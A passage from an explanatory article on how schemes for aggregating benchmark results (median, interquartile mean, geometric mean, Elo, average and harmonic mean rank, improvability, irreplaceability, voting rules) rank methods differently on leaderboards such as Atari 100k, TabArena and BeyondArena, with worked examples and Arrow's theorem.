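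A has a higher median than B because it scores 0.5 on three of the five datasets, while B scores 0 on three. The median does not depend on how good B's two wins are. Ranking by the median also leaves four of the five methods tied.

Agarwal and colleagues studied this choice on Atari 100k, a benchmark in which a program learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five training runs per game, although two runs of the same program can end with very different scores. To see how much this matters, they ran five well-known programs 100 times on every game. They then drew random sets of 3 to 100 of these runs and computed the overall score for each set.

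The field mostly reported the median over games, because one game can make the mean high. But the median was a poor choice with so few runs. It depends on the size of the score on at most two games, and scores of zero on nearly half the games would not change it. It was also biased. For SPR, one of the five programs, the median from 5 runs differed on average from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's real lead of 0.08 over another program. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with an artificial copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one.

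"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the runs of all games, drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With 26 games and 10 runs of each, for example, it drops 65 of the 260 scores at each end and averages the remaining 130. A single extreme game can't dominate it, and it needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

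The interquartile mean ignores a method's best and worst results by design, so it leaves out the results that matter most to someone looking for a method that is occasionally outstanding. In the last column of the table, which is a rough version for five datasets, C, D and E score 0 because each is above the median on only one dataset.

Agarwal and colleagues also define the optimality gap, the average amount by which a program falls short of a score of 1 (human level), with scores above 1 counted as 1. The normalised score has the opposite rule, counting scores below 0 as 0. The optimality gap ignores how far a program exceeds human level and measures only its shortfall on the games it plays worse than that. On 55 Atari games, the programs ranked differently by median, interquartile mean and optimality gap. Recent programs did better on typical games but seemed to do worse than older ones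 on the games where they were below human level.

For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also plotting, for every score, the share of runs that exceed it. If one program's curve is always above another's, any reasonable average will rank it higher. In their plots the curves usually crossed. For example, the program IQN had more runs than Rainbow above any score of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower scores.

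Some researchers have since begun reporting the interquartile mean alongside the mean and median. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports all three for human-normalised Atari scores. The scores come from three runs per game, and the error margins come from 50,000 random resamples of those runs. Agarwal and colleagues had found such margins too narrow with only three runs.

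### Ratios and the geometric mean

Averages of ratios have a problem that computer engineers met long before machine-learning leaderboards existed. To compare computers, they timed each one on several programs and divided the times by those of a reference machine. Philip Fleming and John Wallace showed in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the ordinary mean of these ratios can put a different machine first when the reference changes. A small example with two machines, X and Y, shows how:

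| | X | Y | Y relative to X | X relative to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 s | 40 s | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Program 2 | 90 s | 30 s | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary mean | 55 s | 35 s | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Geometric mean | 42 s | 35 s | 0.82 | 1.22 |

From the same four timings, Y appears 17% slower than X when X is the reference, but X appears 75% slower than Y when Y is the reference.

Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which is the N-th root of the product of the N ratios. By this measure, Y is faster in both cases, and 0.82 is 1 divided by 1.22. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so normalising by the reference machine's times divides every machine's result by the same number and can't affect the order.

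Methods A and B also each come out 12% worse on average when the other is the baseline. B's errors are 0.56 times A's on D1 and D2 and 1.5 times A's on the other three datasets, with a mean of 1.12. A's errors are 1.8 times B's on D1 and D2 and 0.67 times B's on the rest, which also has a mean of 1.12. By the geometric mean, B's errors are 0.8% higher than A's, C's are 5.3% higher, D's 17.5% and E's 18.6%, whichever method is the baseline.

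A single failure can raise a method's geometric mean error without limit. If B's error on D5 were 100 times as large, its geometric mean would be 2.5 times as large, and over 51 datasets it would still rise by 9%. An error of exactly 0 on a single dataset makes the whole mean 0, however bad the other results are. The geometric mean also can't be used on the normalised scores themselves, because any method that falls below the median even once would get 0 overall.

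The geometric mean also gives equal credit for equal ratios between errors, however small the errors are. Halving an error from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the AUC from 0.6 to 0.8, which can turn a nearly useless model into a useful one. Halving it from 0.002 to 0.001 counts just as much but raises the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.999.

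## Where the schemes disagree on real leaderboards

The table shows the five-method example under six schemes, with each method's position in brackets.

| Method | Average rank | Elo rating | Normalised score | Harmonic mean rank | Improvability | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 (1) | 1249 (1) | 0.38 (2) | 2.00 (2) | 20.8% (1) | 0 (5) |
| B | 3.4 (3=) | 1031 (3=) | 0.40 (1) | 1.92 (1) | 22.0% (2) | 2 (1) |
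| C | 2.6 (2) | 1151 (2) | 0.20 (3=) | 2.14 (3) | 23.8% (3) | 1 (2=) |
| D | 3.4 (3=) | 1031 (3=) | 0.20 (3=) | 2.46 (4) | 28.9% (4) | 1 (2=) |
| E | 3.6 (5) | 1000 (5) | 0.20 (3=) | 2.56 (5) | 29.7% (5) | 1 (2=) |

The top method in every column is either A or B. B beats A on D1 and D2 but loses to A on the other three datasets, and the schemes weigh these wins and losses differently.

Average ranks and Elo ratings reward consistency. B finishes one place ahead of A on each of its two good datasets and three places behind on each of the other three, so A leads by seven places in total. The harmonic mean rank rewards first places. B gains 0.5 in reciprocal rank over A twice and loses 0.3 three times, so B leads by 0.1. The normalised score rewards large margins at the top. B gains 0.8 twice and loses 0.5 three times, so it again leads by 0.1. Improvability penalises large relative gaps. A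 is 44.4 percentage points worse than B on two datasets and B is 31.7 points worse than A on three, so A ends up slightly ahead.

The last three comparisons are close enough for a small change to reverse them. If B's error on D1 had been 0.08 instead of 0.10, B would also have been first on improvability, but the average ranks and Elo ratings would not have changed.

### TabArena in June 2025

Real leaderboards contain methods of both kinds. The next table gives the positions of seven of the 44 entries on the first TabArena leaderboard, as Erickson and colleagues published it. T+E means tuned and ensembled, and D means default settings.

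| Entry | Elo and average rank | Normalised score | Improvability | Harmonic mean rank | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (T+E) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| TabM (T+E) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LightGBM (T+E) | 3 | 4 | 6= | 7= | 2 |
| CatBoost (T+E) | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| TabPFNv2 (T+E) | 11 | 3 | 6= | 1 | 11 |
| TabICL (D) | 14 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| TabDPT (D) | 21 | 17 | 20 | 4 | 7 |

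The last column gives a number of datasets, and the others give positions. TabPFNv2 is 11th on Elo, third on normalised score and first on harmonic mean rank. CatBoost is the real counterpart of method A. It is never first on a dataset, yet it is fourth on Elo and third on improvability because it is rarely far behind.

Imputation contributes to TabPFNv2's low Elo position, but it cannot fully explain why the schemes disagree. TabDPT ran on every dataset, yet it is fourth on one scheme and 21st on another because it is very good on some datasets and ordinary or worse on many others. It came first on seven datasets, more than any entry except TabPFNv2, but its average rank is only 20.3, which means it wins about 55% of its comparisons.

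The schemes also disagree further down the leaderboard, in the opposite direction. The tuned and ensembled Explainable Boosting Machine is 22nd on Elo but 28th on improvability, behind default XGBoost and default LightGBM, which both have lower Elo ratings. It wins more comparisons than they do, but its errors are on average further from the best.

### Two leaders in October 2026

By October 2026, foundation models had taken all the top places on TabArena. In the snapshot that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, different schemes put different models first:

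| Entry | Elo rating | Average rank | Normalised score | Harmonic mean rank | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 6.2 | 0.885 | 2.4 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | 1948 | 6.5 | 0.903 | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| TabFM | 1781 | 12.3 | 0.738 | 3.7 | 6.6% |
| Causilo | 1780 | 12.3 | 0.708 | 7.0 | 9.1% |

Kumo-Tabular leads on Elo and average rank, and LimiX-2 leads on the other three measures. The 9-point Elo gap implies that Kumo-Tabular beats LimiX-2 on about 51% of datasets, and it is small compared with the error margins of both ratings. The relative difference in improvability is larger, with LimiX-2 about a quarter lower. LimiX-2 therefore wins slightly fewer comparisons but tends to stay closer to the best error when it is not first.

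TabFM and Causilo, lower down, better illustrate what a rating can hide. They are level on Elo and average rank, but TabFM's harmonic mean rank is about half of Causilo's. Over 51 datasets, the reciprocals of TabFM's ranks sum to about 13.8, against 7.3 for Causilo. With equal average ranks, this is possible only if TabFM is more often at or near the top and also more often far down. TabFM is therefore the better first choice for someone who will try several models, while Causilo is probably better for someone who can run only one and wants consistent results.

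*Seldon TFM family* (2026), Neuralk-AI's report on its own tabular models, gives a later snapshot from 16 November 2026. The leaderboard then had 109 entries, and a newer version of LimiX-2 was 27 Elo points ahead of Kumo-Tabular, so the Elo leader had changed within weeks. The report gives only Elo ratings, so it doesn't show whether the schemes still had different leaders.

### LimiX-2 on BeyondArena

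On BeyondArena, TabArena's successor, Kumo-Tabular is first under every scheme in the October snapshot. The disagreement is about the places behind it. LimiX-2 and Causilo change places depending on the scheme:

| Entry | Elo | Normalised score | Improvability | Harmonic mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causilo | 1329 (4) | 0.558 (6) | 12.0% (7) | 6.6 (7) |
| LimiX-2 | 1289 (7) | 0.570 (4) | 10.1% (3) | 3.1 (2) |

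On a leaderboard of 41 entries and 142 datasets, LimiX-2 places higher by harmonic mean rank than by Elo on both regression and classification. It is second by harmonic mean rank on each, but sixth by Elo on the 44 regression datasets and eighth by Elo on the 98 classification datasets.

LimiX-2 has an average rank of 13.1 but a harmonic mean rank of 3.1, which means it often ranks at the very top and often much lower. Some entries on this leaderboard include imputed results, which would produce this pattern, as they did for TabPFNv2 on TabArena. If LimiX-2 is one of those entries, its Elo position is low partly because of datasets it could not run on. That would matter a great deal to someone with a very large dataset but hardly at all to someone with a small one.

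### Two imaginary methods

Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that these differences between TabArena's metrics are minor compared with what all the metrics leave out. Tschalzev also co-authored TabArena. The analysis uses the June 2026 results for 27 models on 51 datasets, with one entry per model (tuned and ensembled where possible, otherwise default).

Tschalzev and colleagues first computed how strongly the metrics correlate across models. Elo, average rank and win rate gave nearly identical orders, as they must on a complete table. The normalised score, harmonic mean rank and improvability also largely agreed with Elo. They conclude that the metrics mostly measure one thing, which they describe as consistency and avoiding failure.

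One test of what the metrics reward added an imaginary model to the leaderboard and recomputed every metric. In one experiment, the model had the same rank on every dataset, and that rank was raised step by step from last to first. When it was sixth on every dataset, the model was already first on Elo and average rank, even though five other models, not always the same five, beat it on each dataset.

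Among 28 models, one that always comes sixth beats 22 of its 27 rivals on each dataset, a win rate of 81%. It comes first overall as long as no real model has an average rank of 6 or better. The same would happen on TabArena's larger leaderboard of October 2026, where the best average rank was Kumo-Tabular's 6.2. A 100th entry that always came sixth would be first on Elo, but at least five real entries would stay ahead of it on harmonic mean rank.

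In the other experiment, the imaginary model came either first or last on each dataset, and Tschalzev and colleagues varied the share of first places. Even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it ranked outside the top ten on all five main metrics except the harmonic mean rank.

A model that always finishes first or last has a win rate equal to its share of first places. To match the 81% win rate of the model that is always sixth, it would need to come first on 42 of the 51 datasets. It would need only 7 first places to match that model on harmonic mean rank. Under win rate, it takes several first places to make up for each last place, whereas a last place has little effect on harmonic mean rank.

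These experiments show how the metrics respond to extreme cases, which are easy to reason about. They do not show that leaderboards often misrank real models this badly. No serious model is last among 28 on nearly half of its datasets, behind k-nearest neighbours and a linear model. Real specialists usually drop to the middle of the table when they fail, which lowers their overall standing much less.

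### Counting where a model is irreplaceable

As a complement to the existing metrics, Tschalzev and colleagues propose counting the datasets on which a model offers something no other model does. The method uses the separate errors on each split, which the usual schemes average away:

1. On each dataset, find the model with the lowest average error.
2. Compare it with every other model, split by split, using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. This test checks whether one model's errors are consistently lower than another's.
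3. Keep the best model and every model that it does not significantly beat. These form the peak set of the dataset.

On a given dataset, a model is *irreplaceable* if it is the only member of the peak set and *sufficient* if it belongs to the set at all. It is *fallible* if the median model significantly beats it, and *redundant* if it is neither sufficient nor fallible.

Suppose that in the five-method example the test can't separate errors that differ by 0.01 on D3 and D4 or by 10 on D5, but detects all larger differences. B is irreplaceable on D1 and D2. The peak set contains C and A on D3, D and A on D4, and E and A on D5. A therefore has the highest sufficiency, with three datasets, although it never ranks first. B is sufficient on two datasets and fallible on three. C, D and E are each sufficient on one dataset and irreplaceable on none, because A does about as well wherever they win.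 Counting first places would have made each of them look uniquely best on one dataset.

On TabArena, 9 of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. The results differ from the leaderboard in both directions:

- RealMLP, which was first on Elo when TabArena appeared, is never irreplaceable, is sufficient on only two datasets and ranks 13th on sufficiency. Its strength is avoiding bad results, as it has the second-best fallibility count.
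- CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA fail on many datasets and are rarely sufficient, but each is irreplaceable somewhere.
- TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 look alike on the usual metrics, but each is irreplaceable on several datasets, and these are different datasets.

Tschalzev and colleagues also added the models in order of release to see which had improved on the best results at the time. TabPFNv2 would have been irreplaceable on 17 datasets when it came out, by far the largest advance. TabICLv2, a later model, was still irreplaceable on 9 in the final comparison. On another 9 datasets, no new model had improved on the older baselines. An average rank cannot show this because it mixes datasets where the field is advancing with datasets where it has stopped.

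*Beyond IID* uses a similar test to compare families of models on BeyondArena's 142 datasets. Three untuned foundation models had worse average results than tuned conventional methods on large tables and several other parts of the benchmark. Yet foundation models were significantly better than the conventional methods on 50% of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional method on another 20%. Someone who reads only the averages for these parts might not try a foundation model.

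### How far to trust the counts

Calling a model "irreplaceable" is a strong claim, and the evidence for it depends on the statistical test. Tschalzev and colleagues admit that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two models are equally good. On a dataset with few splits or noisy errors, the test may find no significant differences, so many models count as sufficient. A model's score therefore depends partly on how precisely the benchmark measures each dataset. Changing the 5% significance threshold slightly can also move a model from one category to another. Tschalzev and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the usual ones, between 1% and 10%, separated signal from noise fairly well, while higher ones brought in generally weak models.

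The counts also depend on which other models take part. If someone publishes a near-copy of an irreplaceable model, neither the copy nor the original is irreplaceable any more. This exposes slightly changed versions of the current leader, which would get excellent Elo ratings, but it also takes credit away from the original. Tschalzev and colleagues therefore offer a version that also credits the first model to reach a level of performance. They warn that a family with many members, such as foundation models, has more chances to produce an irreplaceable model.

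Errors in the benchmark affect the counts. TabSTAR, one of the nine irreplaceable models, was pretrained on some of TabArena's datasets, so its apparent strengths may come from leaked data. The counts also leave out training time, memory and ease of interpretation, any of which may determine which model is chosen in practice.

Tschalzev and colleagues found that irreplaceability had the weakest correlation with the usual metrics, but they included only models in the top ten on at least one of Elo, improvability, irreplaceability and sufficiency. They left out models that are bad at everything, on which all the metrics agree, so the correlation would probably be higher over all 27 models.

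### The case for a robust default

The leaderboard is arguably right about both imaginary methods, since someone who needs a safe default should prefer a model that is always sixth of 28 to one that is first on half of the datasets and worst on the rest. Tschalzev and colleagues agree that the usual metrics are well suited to finding robust defaults, and say their own counts are not meant to replace those metrics.

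Ranks don't show how much always being sixth costs, though. Irreplaceability doesn't settle this either, because a significant difference can still be tiny.

The argument changes when a user can try more than one method. Suppose that someone runs two methods from the example on each dataset and always manages to keep the better one. The table gives the average improvability of the result:

| Methods tried | Improvability |
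|---|---|
| A only | 20.8% |
| A and C | 19.8% |
| A and D | 19.8% |
| A and E | 19.8% |
| A and B | 3.0% |

C is second on both average rank and Elo, where it leads B by 120 points, but adding C to A gains almost nothing. Adding B removes nearly all of the avoidable error, because B is good where A is weak. In practice the gain would be smaller, since validation data sometimes favours the wrong method, but the order in which to try the methods would probably be the same.

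Erickson and colleagues, who built the TabArena leaderboard, warn that a single metric gives the false impression that lower-ranked models are unnecessary. In a simulation, an ensemble of all the models in TabArena did better than any individual model, and the models with the largest weights were not always at the top of the leaderboard. The researchers suspect that this mismatch is partly an artefact, because the procedure that sets the weights favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

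Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that users with time to experiment start with a robust model, then try one with high sufficiency, and then the irreplaceable ones. On the June 2026 results, this would mean TabPFN-2.6, then TabICLv2, then specialists such as CatBoost and TabDPT.

### Matching the scheme to the purpose

Either average rank or Elo is a safe default, with improvability as a second check for large failures. The number of datasets on which a model is significantly worse than the median is another useful check.

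Harmonic mean rank, the number of first places and the normalised score are better guides to which model has the best chance of top performance on a new problem. But all three can credit the same strength twice. If two nearly identical models usually finish first and second, both get an excellent harmonic mean rank, but trying the second after the first gains almost nothing. For someone who already has a good model, it is more useful to check where no other model can match a candidate, or to test how much the candidate adds to what they have.

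Of these schemes, only improvability directly measures how much more error a method has than the best one. In October 2026, tuned and ensembled LightGBM had an average improvability of 17.1% on TabArena, which gave teams using it a good reason to test a newer model. Kumo-Tabular had 4.4%, so teams already using it had much less to gain by switching to LimiX-2, whichever of the two was officially in the lead.

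*Beyond IID* advises researchers to report whichever of Elo, improvability, share of first places or time needed to reach a given performance fits their question, and Elo if they have no preference. This is reasonable if they choose before they see the results. If they choose afterwards, a developer could present LimiX-2 as second on BeyondArena by harmonic mean rank, and a competitor could present it as seventh by Elo.

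## How the ordering depends on the methods and datasets included

A developer who can't choose the scheme can still influence the ordering by choosing which methods and datasets to include. Most schemes score a method partly by comparing it with the other methods included. Adding one method can therefore reverse the order of two others whose results haven't changed.

### Adding a copy of a method

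Suppose someone adds a sixth method, E2, to the five-method example. E2 is a copy of E with slightly worse settings, and its error is 0.5% higher than E's on every dataset. The table shows three scores before and after E2 is added.

| Method | Average rank | with E2 | Elo rating | with E2 | Normalised score | with E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1249 | 1188 | 0.380 | 0.416 |
| B | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1031 | 949 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
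| C | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1151 | 1102 | 0.200 | 0.276 |
| D | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1031 | 975 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| E | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1000 | 1000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| E2 | – | 4.6 | – | 868 | – | 0.187 |

Adding E2 moves E from last place to third on average rank and Elo, past both B and D. E2 never beats E, so E's rank on each dataset stays the same. B drops one place on D3, D4 and D5, where it already lost to E and now also loses to E2. A slightly worse copy of E worsens any other method's average rank by the share of datasets on which that method loses to E, which is 0.6 for B, 0.4 for D, and 0.2 for A and C.

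More copies have a larger effect. With nine copies, E's average rank would still be 3.6, but A's would be 2.0 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8. E, the worst of the original five on this measure, would then be first.

The normalised score changes for a different reason, which is that a sixth method moves the median. On D1 the median was C's error, 0.20. With six methods it lies halfway between the third and fourth errors, at 0.21. A's lead over the median grows from 0.02 to 0.03, while B already had the maximum score of 1, so it can't gain. Similar shifts on the other datasets put A ahead of B.

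Improvability doesn't change for any of the five, because a new method affects it only by setting a new lowest error on a dataset, and E2 never does. Improvability equals 1 − best/err, so A's advantage over B on D3 is best × (1/0.20 − 1/0.30), which shrinks when the best error falls. If a new method reached an error of 0.14 on D3, where the best is now 0.19, and came last everywhere else, A's advantage on D3 would drop from 31.7 to 23.3 percentage points. B would then take the lead with the lower average improvability, 25.3% against 25.8% for A.

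Real leaderboards contain many near-copies. On TabArena, the tuned-and-ensembled version of a model usually beats its default and tuned versions, so including those versions helps it in the same way that E2 helps E. In June 2025, TabICL and TabDPT had only one entry each and did not get this help.

### The same two classifiers, different verdicts

Significance tests based on average ranks have the same problem. The usual test divides the difference between two methods' average ranks by √(M(M + 1)/(6N)), where M is the number of methods and N the number of datasets. The difference counts as significant if the result exceeds a threshold. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that whether two methods differ significantly can depend on which other methods are in the test.

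Their real example uses the accuracy of seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. When the pool also contained a decision tree and another relative of naive Bayes, the test statistic was 3.06, above the significance threshold of 2.64. When a second decision tree replaced that relative, the statistic fell to 2.46 and the difference was no longer significant, although the accuracies of naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes had not changed.

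Benavoli and colleagues then kept the same two classifiers in the pool and tried every way of choosing the rest from the other five. The difference between the two was significant in 7 of 10 pools of four classifiers, 9 of 10 pools of five, and 3 of 5 pools of six.

Two artificial examples show that adding methods to a comparison can make two equal methods appear different or hide a real difference. In the first, two methods each win 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a direct comparison finds no difference. Adding three other methods moves their average ranks 1.5 places apart, which is significant under the test based on average ranks. In the second, one method is better than its rival, and a simple count of wins detects this in 94% of simulated comparisons. When the pool also contains three much stronger methods, the average-rank test detects it in only 4.6%. The stronger methods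 never rank between the two, so the gap in rank stays the same, but the larger pool makes the gap required for significance √5 times as large.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe how a researcher could unintentionally favour a new method by including weaker variants of it in the comparison. Suppose the new method and five such variants are compared with an established rival. When the new method beats the rival, the variants often do too, which puts the rival six places behind. When the new method loses, the rival is only one place ahead. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For the two Bayes classifiers, this test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other methods are included.

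### RealMLP on TabArena, 2025 and 2026

Adding a new method can change the scores of older methods even if nobody reruns them. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a later foundation model, reports new runs only for its own models and takes all other TabArena results from the official leaderboard.

Between June 2025 and October 2026, the TabArena leaderboard grew from 44 entries to 99. Over the same period, the normalised score of tuned and ensembled RealMLP fell from 0.537 to 0.293, and its Elo rating fell from 1569 to 1476. The added entries probably explain these drops, but TabArena is updated over time, so someone may also have rerun RealMLP and got different errors.

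Improvability provides a check, because the pool affects it only through the best error on each dataset. If new models lower the best errors, the improvability of every older entry with unchanged errors should rise by a similar amount. The table compares the results of Erickson and colleagues with the snapshot in Cheng and colleagues. Entries marked T are tuned but not ensembled.

| Entry | Elo, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, June 2025 | Improvability, October 2026 | Rise in points |
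|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (T+E) | 1569 | 1476 | 6.4% | 15.1% | 8.7 |
| TabM (T+E) | 1552 | 1422 | 6.7% | 16.2% | 9.5 |
| LightGBM (T+E) | 1532 | 1411 | 8.3% | 17.1% | 8.8 |
| CatBoost (T+E) | 1489 | 1400 | 7.6% | 16.7% | 9.1 |
| CatBoost (T) | 1475 | 1389 | 7.8% | 16.9% | 9.1 |
| RealMLP (T) | 1349 | 1406 | 9.8% | 16.3% | 6.5 |

Tuned RealMLP's Elo rating rose while all the others fell, and its improvability rose by only 6.5 points. It went from 126 Elo points behind tuned CatBoost to 17 ahead. If the errors had not changed, RealMLP would have to beat about seven more of the newly added methods than CatBoost does on an average dataset. A rerun or a new version with lower errors seems more likely.

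The tuned-and-ensembled entry's rise of 8.7 points is similar to that of the other models. Any change in its errors was therefore probably small, and an improvement would have raised the scores. The fall in its normalised score and Elo rating therefore comes mainly from the newcomers. Twenty entries now rank above it, and the best and median errors that define the normalised score are both harder to beat.

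The change in Elo also shows how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits. If the model were exactly right, the gap between RealMLP and the default random forest would be the same in any pool of methods, apart from noise. RealMLP's implied win rate against the forest fell from 96% to 94%, although their actual record against each other has probably changed little or not at all.

Some pairs also changed places. With both methods tuned and ensembled, XGBoost was 11 rating points ahead of ModernNCA in June 2025 and 9 behind in October 2026. Their improvability rose by 8.7 and 9.3 points respectively, so there is no sign that their errors changed. Both gaps are small compared with the ratings' error margins, as is typical of pairs that a change of pool can reverse.

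### Arrow's theorem

A better scheme may avoid such reversals only by introducing another problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, in work on elections, that every rule for combining rankings has to break at least one of a few reasonable-looking conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to benchmarks, treating metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters. The theorem also holds with datasets as voters, so it applies to any comparison of at least three methods on at least two datasets.

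| Premise | What it requires of a leaderboard | Rules that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible set of rankings | Rules that apply only if the rankings follow a certain pattern |
| Social ordering | The rule can compare any two methods, and the results contain no cycles | Pairwise majority, partial orders |
| Weak Pareto | A method that beats another on every dataset ranks above it | Number of first places, which can leave the two tied |
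| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two methods depends only on which of them is better on each dataset | Average rank, Elo, harmonic mean rank, number of first places |
| Non-dictatorship | No single dataset decides the order whatever happens on the others | Ranking by one chosen dataset |

A small example shows why the premises conflict. Suppose three methods finish in the order X, Y, Z on one dataset and Y, Z, X on another. X and Y have each beaten the other once, as have X and Z. A rule that compares only two methods at a time, and treats all datasets and all methods alike, must score both pairs as ties. Y and Z would then be level with X and therefore with each other, but Y beat Z on both datasets, so Y should rank higher.

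Average rank avoids the contradiction by letting the third method affect how each pair is ordered, which the independence premise forbids. It gives Y 1.5, X 2.0 and Z 2.5, so it ranks Y above X and X above Z although both pairs are split evenly. Arrow's result is stronger than this small case because it assumes only that no single voter is a dictator, not that the rule treats all voters alike.

The theorem covers rules that use only the order of the methods. The normalised score and improvability also use the size of the errors, but they still violate independence, because the best and median errors depend on which methods are included. The raw mean satisfies independence, since the order of two methods depends only on their own errors, but it comes close to dictatorship when the units differ. In the example with prices in dollars, the overall order was the same as the order on D5.

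### Fixed reference points

A ranking can avoid depending on the pool of methods by keeping the size of the errors and measuring them against a fixed reference. For example, on the scale from a constant predictor to a perfect method, A stays ahead of B with or without E2. Ranking by the geometric mean of the errors also avoids this dependence.

This works because errors contain more information than ranks, but someone has to decide how much weight to give the extra information. The fixed scale and the geometric mean weight it differently, and the data don't determine which to use.

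### Rankings that follow a pattern

Gordienko and colleagues instead drop the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings. They argue that real metrics don't produce arbitrary rankings, and that pairwise majority works well if the rankings have enough structure.

They first show how it can fail. HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, records several metrics for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models have these results:

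| Model | Accuracy | Time | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 bytes |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so pairwise majority voting over the three metrics produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles on 51 of the 57 subjects.

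Average rank cannot produce cycles, but adding a method can change the order of the others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude down to fifth. Similar reversals occurred on 44 subjects.

*Beyond Arrow* gives three patterns that rule out cycles, the first two only when the number of metrics is odd:

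- Single-peaked rankings. It is possible to arrange the models along a line, for example by size, so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings. Any set of models splits into two groups, and each metric places one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which.
- Near-consensus. Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

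One study tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on all 57 subjects. For 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the patterns that guarantee a proper ordering by pairwise majority held on every subject. With only accuracy metrics, which measure nearly the same thing, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of cases, compared with 33% when a speed or length metric was included. Pairwise majority gave a proper ordering much more often than the patterns guarantee, in about 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

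This is less encouraging for a leaderboard with many methods and datasets. Larger sets of models satisfied the patterns less often, and only four of 80 OpenML datasets satisfied any of them. Pairwise majority still gave a full ordering on 40 of those datasets and a single overall winner on another 21.

The five-method example isn't single-peaked either if the datasets are the voters. Single-peaked rankings allow the methods to be arranged on a line so that each dataset's lowest-ranked method is at one of the two ends, which means at most two methods can come last. In the example, B, D and E each come last on some dataset. Pairwise majority still orders the five methods without a cycle, and adding E2 doesn't change that order.

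### Other voting rules

If a rule has to break independence, it may still break it rarely. Rofin and colleagues measured this on the GLUE and SuperGLUE language benchmarks. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the first two. They repeated this 50 times. The average counts were:

| Rule | GLUE (30 systems) | SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
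|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| First places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Borda count, which gives the same order as average rank, and the Dowdall rule, the counterpart of harmonic mean rank, were among the least stable rules. Copeland and minimax compare methods in pairs. A method's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats on most datasets minus the number that beat it on most datasets. Minimax ranks methods by their worst pairwise defeat, so a method does well if no rival beats it on many datasets.

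Minimax is stable partly because it leaves many systems tied. Of the 30 GLUE systems, 21 tied with at least one other under Minimax, compared with 6 under Copeland. Copeland is therefore the more useful alternative for ranking a whole leaderboard. In the example, it gives A 4, C 2, D 0, E −2 and B −4, and adding E2 again leaves the order of the five unchanged.

The Copeland score is no better than average rank at finding specialists, since it puts B last.

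### Leaving some methods unranked

A ranking can also leave some pairs of methods unordered. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, do this for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. On each test problem they measure the lowest loss reached within a fixed time and the time needed to reach a given loss. One optimizer ranks above another only if it is better on at least one of these measures and no worse on the other. If each is better on one measure, the two are incomparable.

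One study compared three optimizers (plain stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam) on eight problems, which gave eight partial rankings. It then computed how central each ranking was among the eight, instead of averaging them. The most central ranking scored 0.65 and the most unusual one 0.29. The unusual one came from a network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where plain gradient descent surprisingly did better than its two refinements, momentum and Adam.

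This describes a benchmark more accurately than a single ordering does, and it can show the benchmark's designers which problems are unusual. It is less useful for choosing between methods. If the five datasets of the example were the criteria, no two of the original methods would be comparable, because each beats every other on at least one dataset. Only E and E2 would have a definite order.

### Weights that ignore copies

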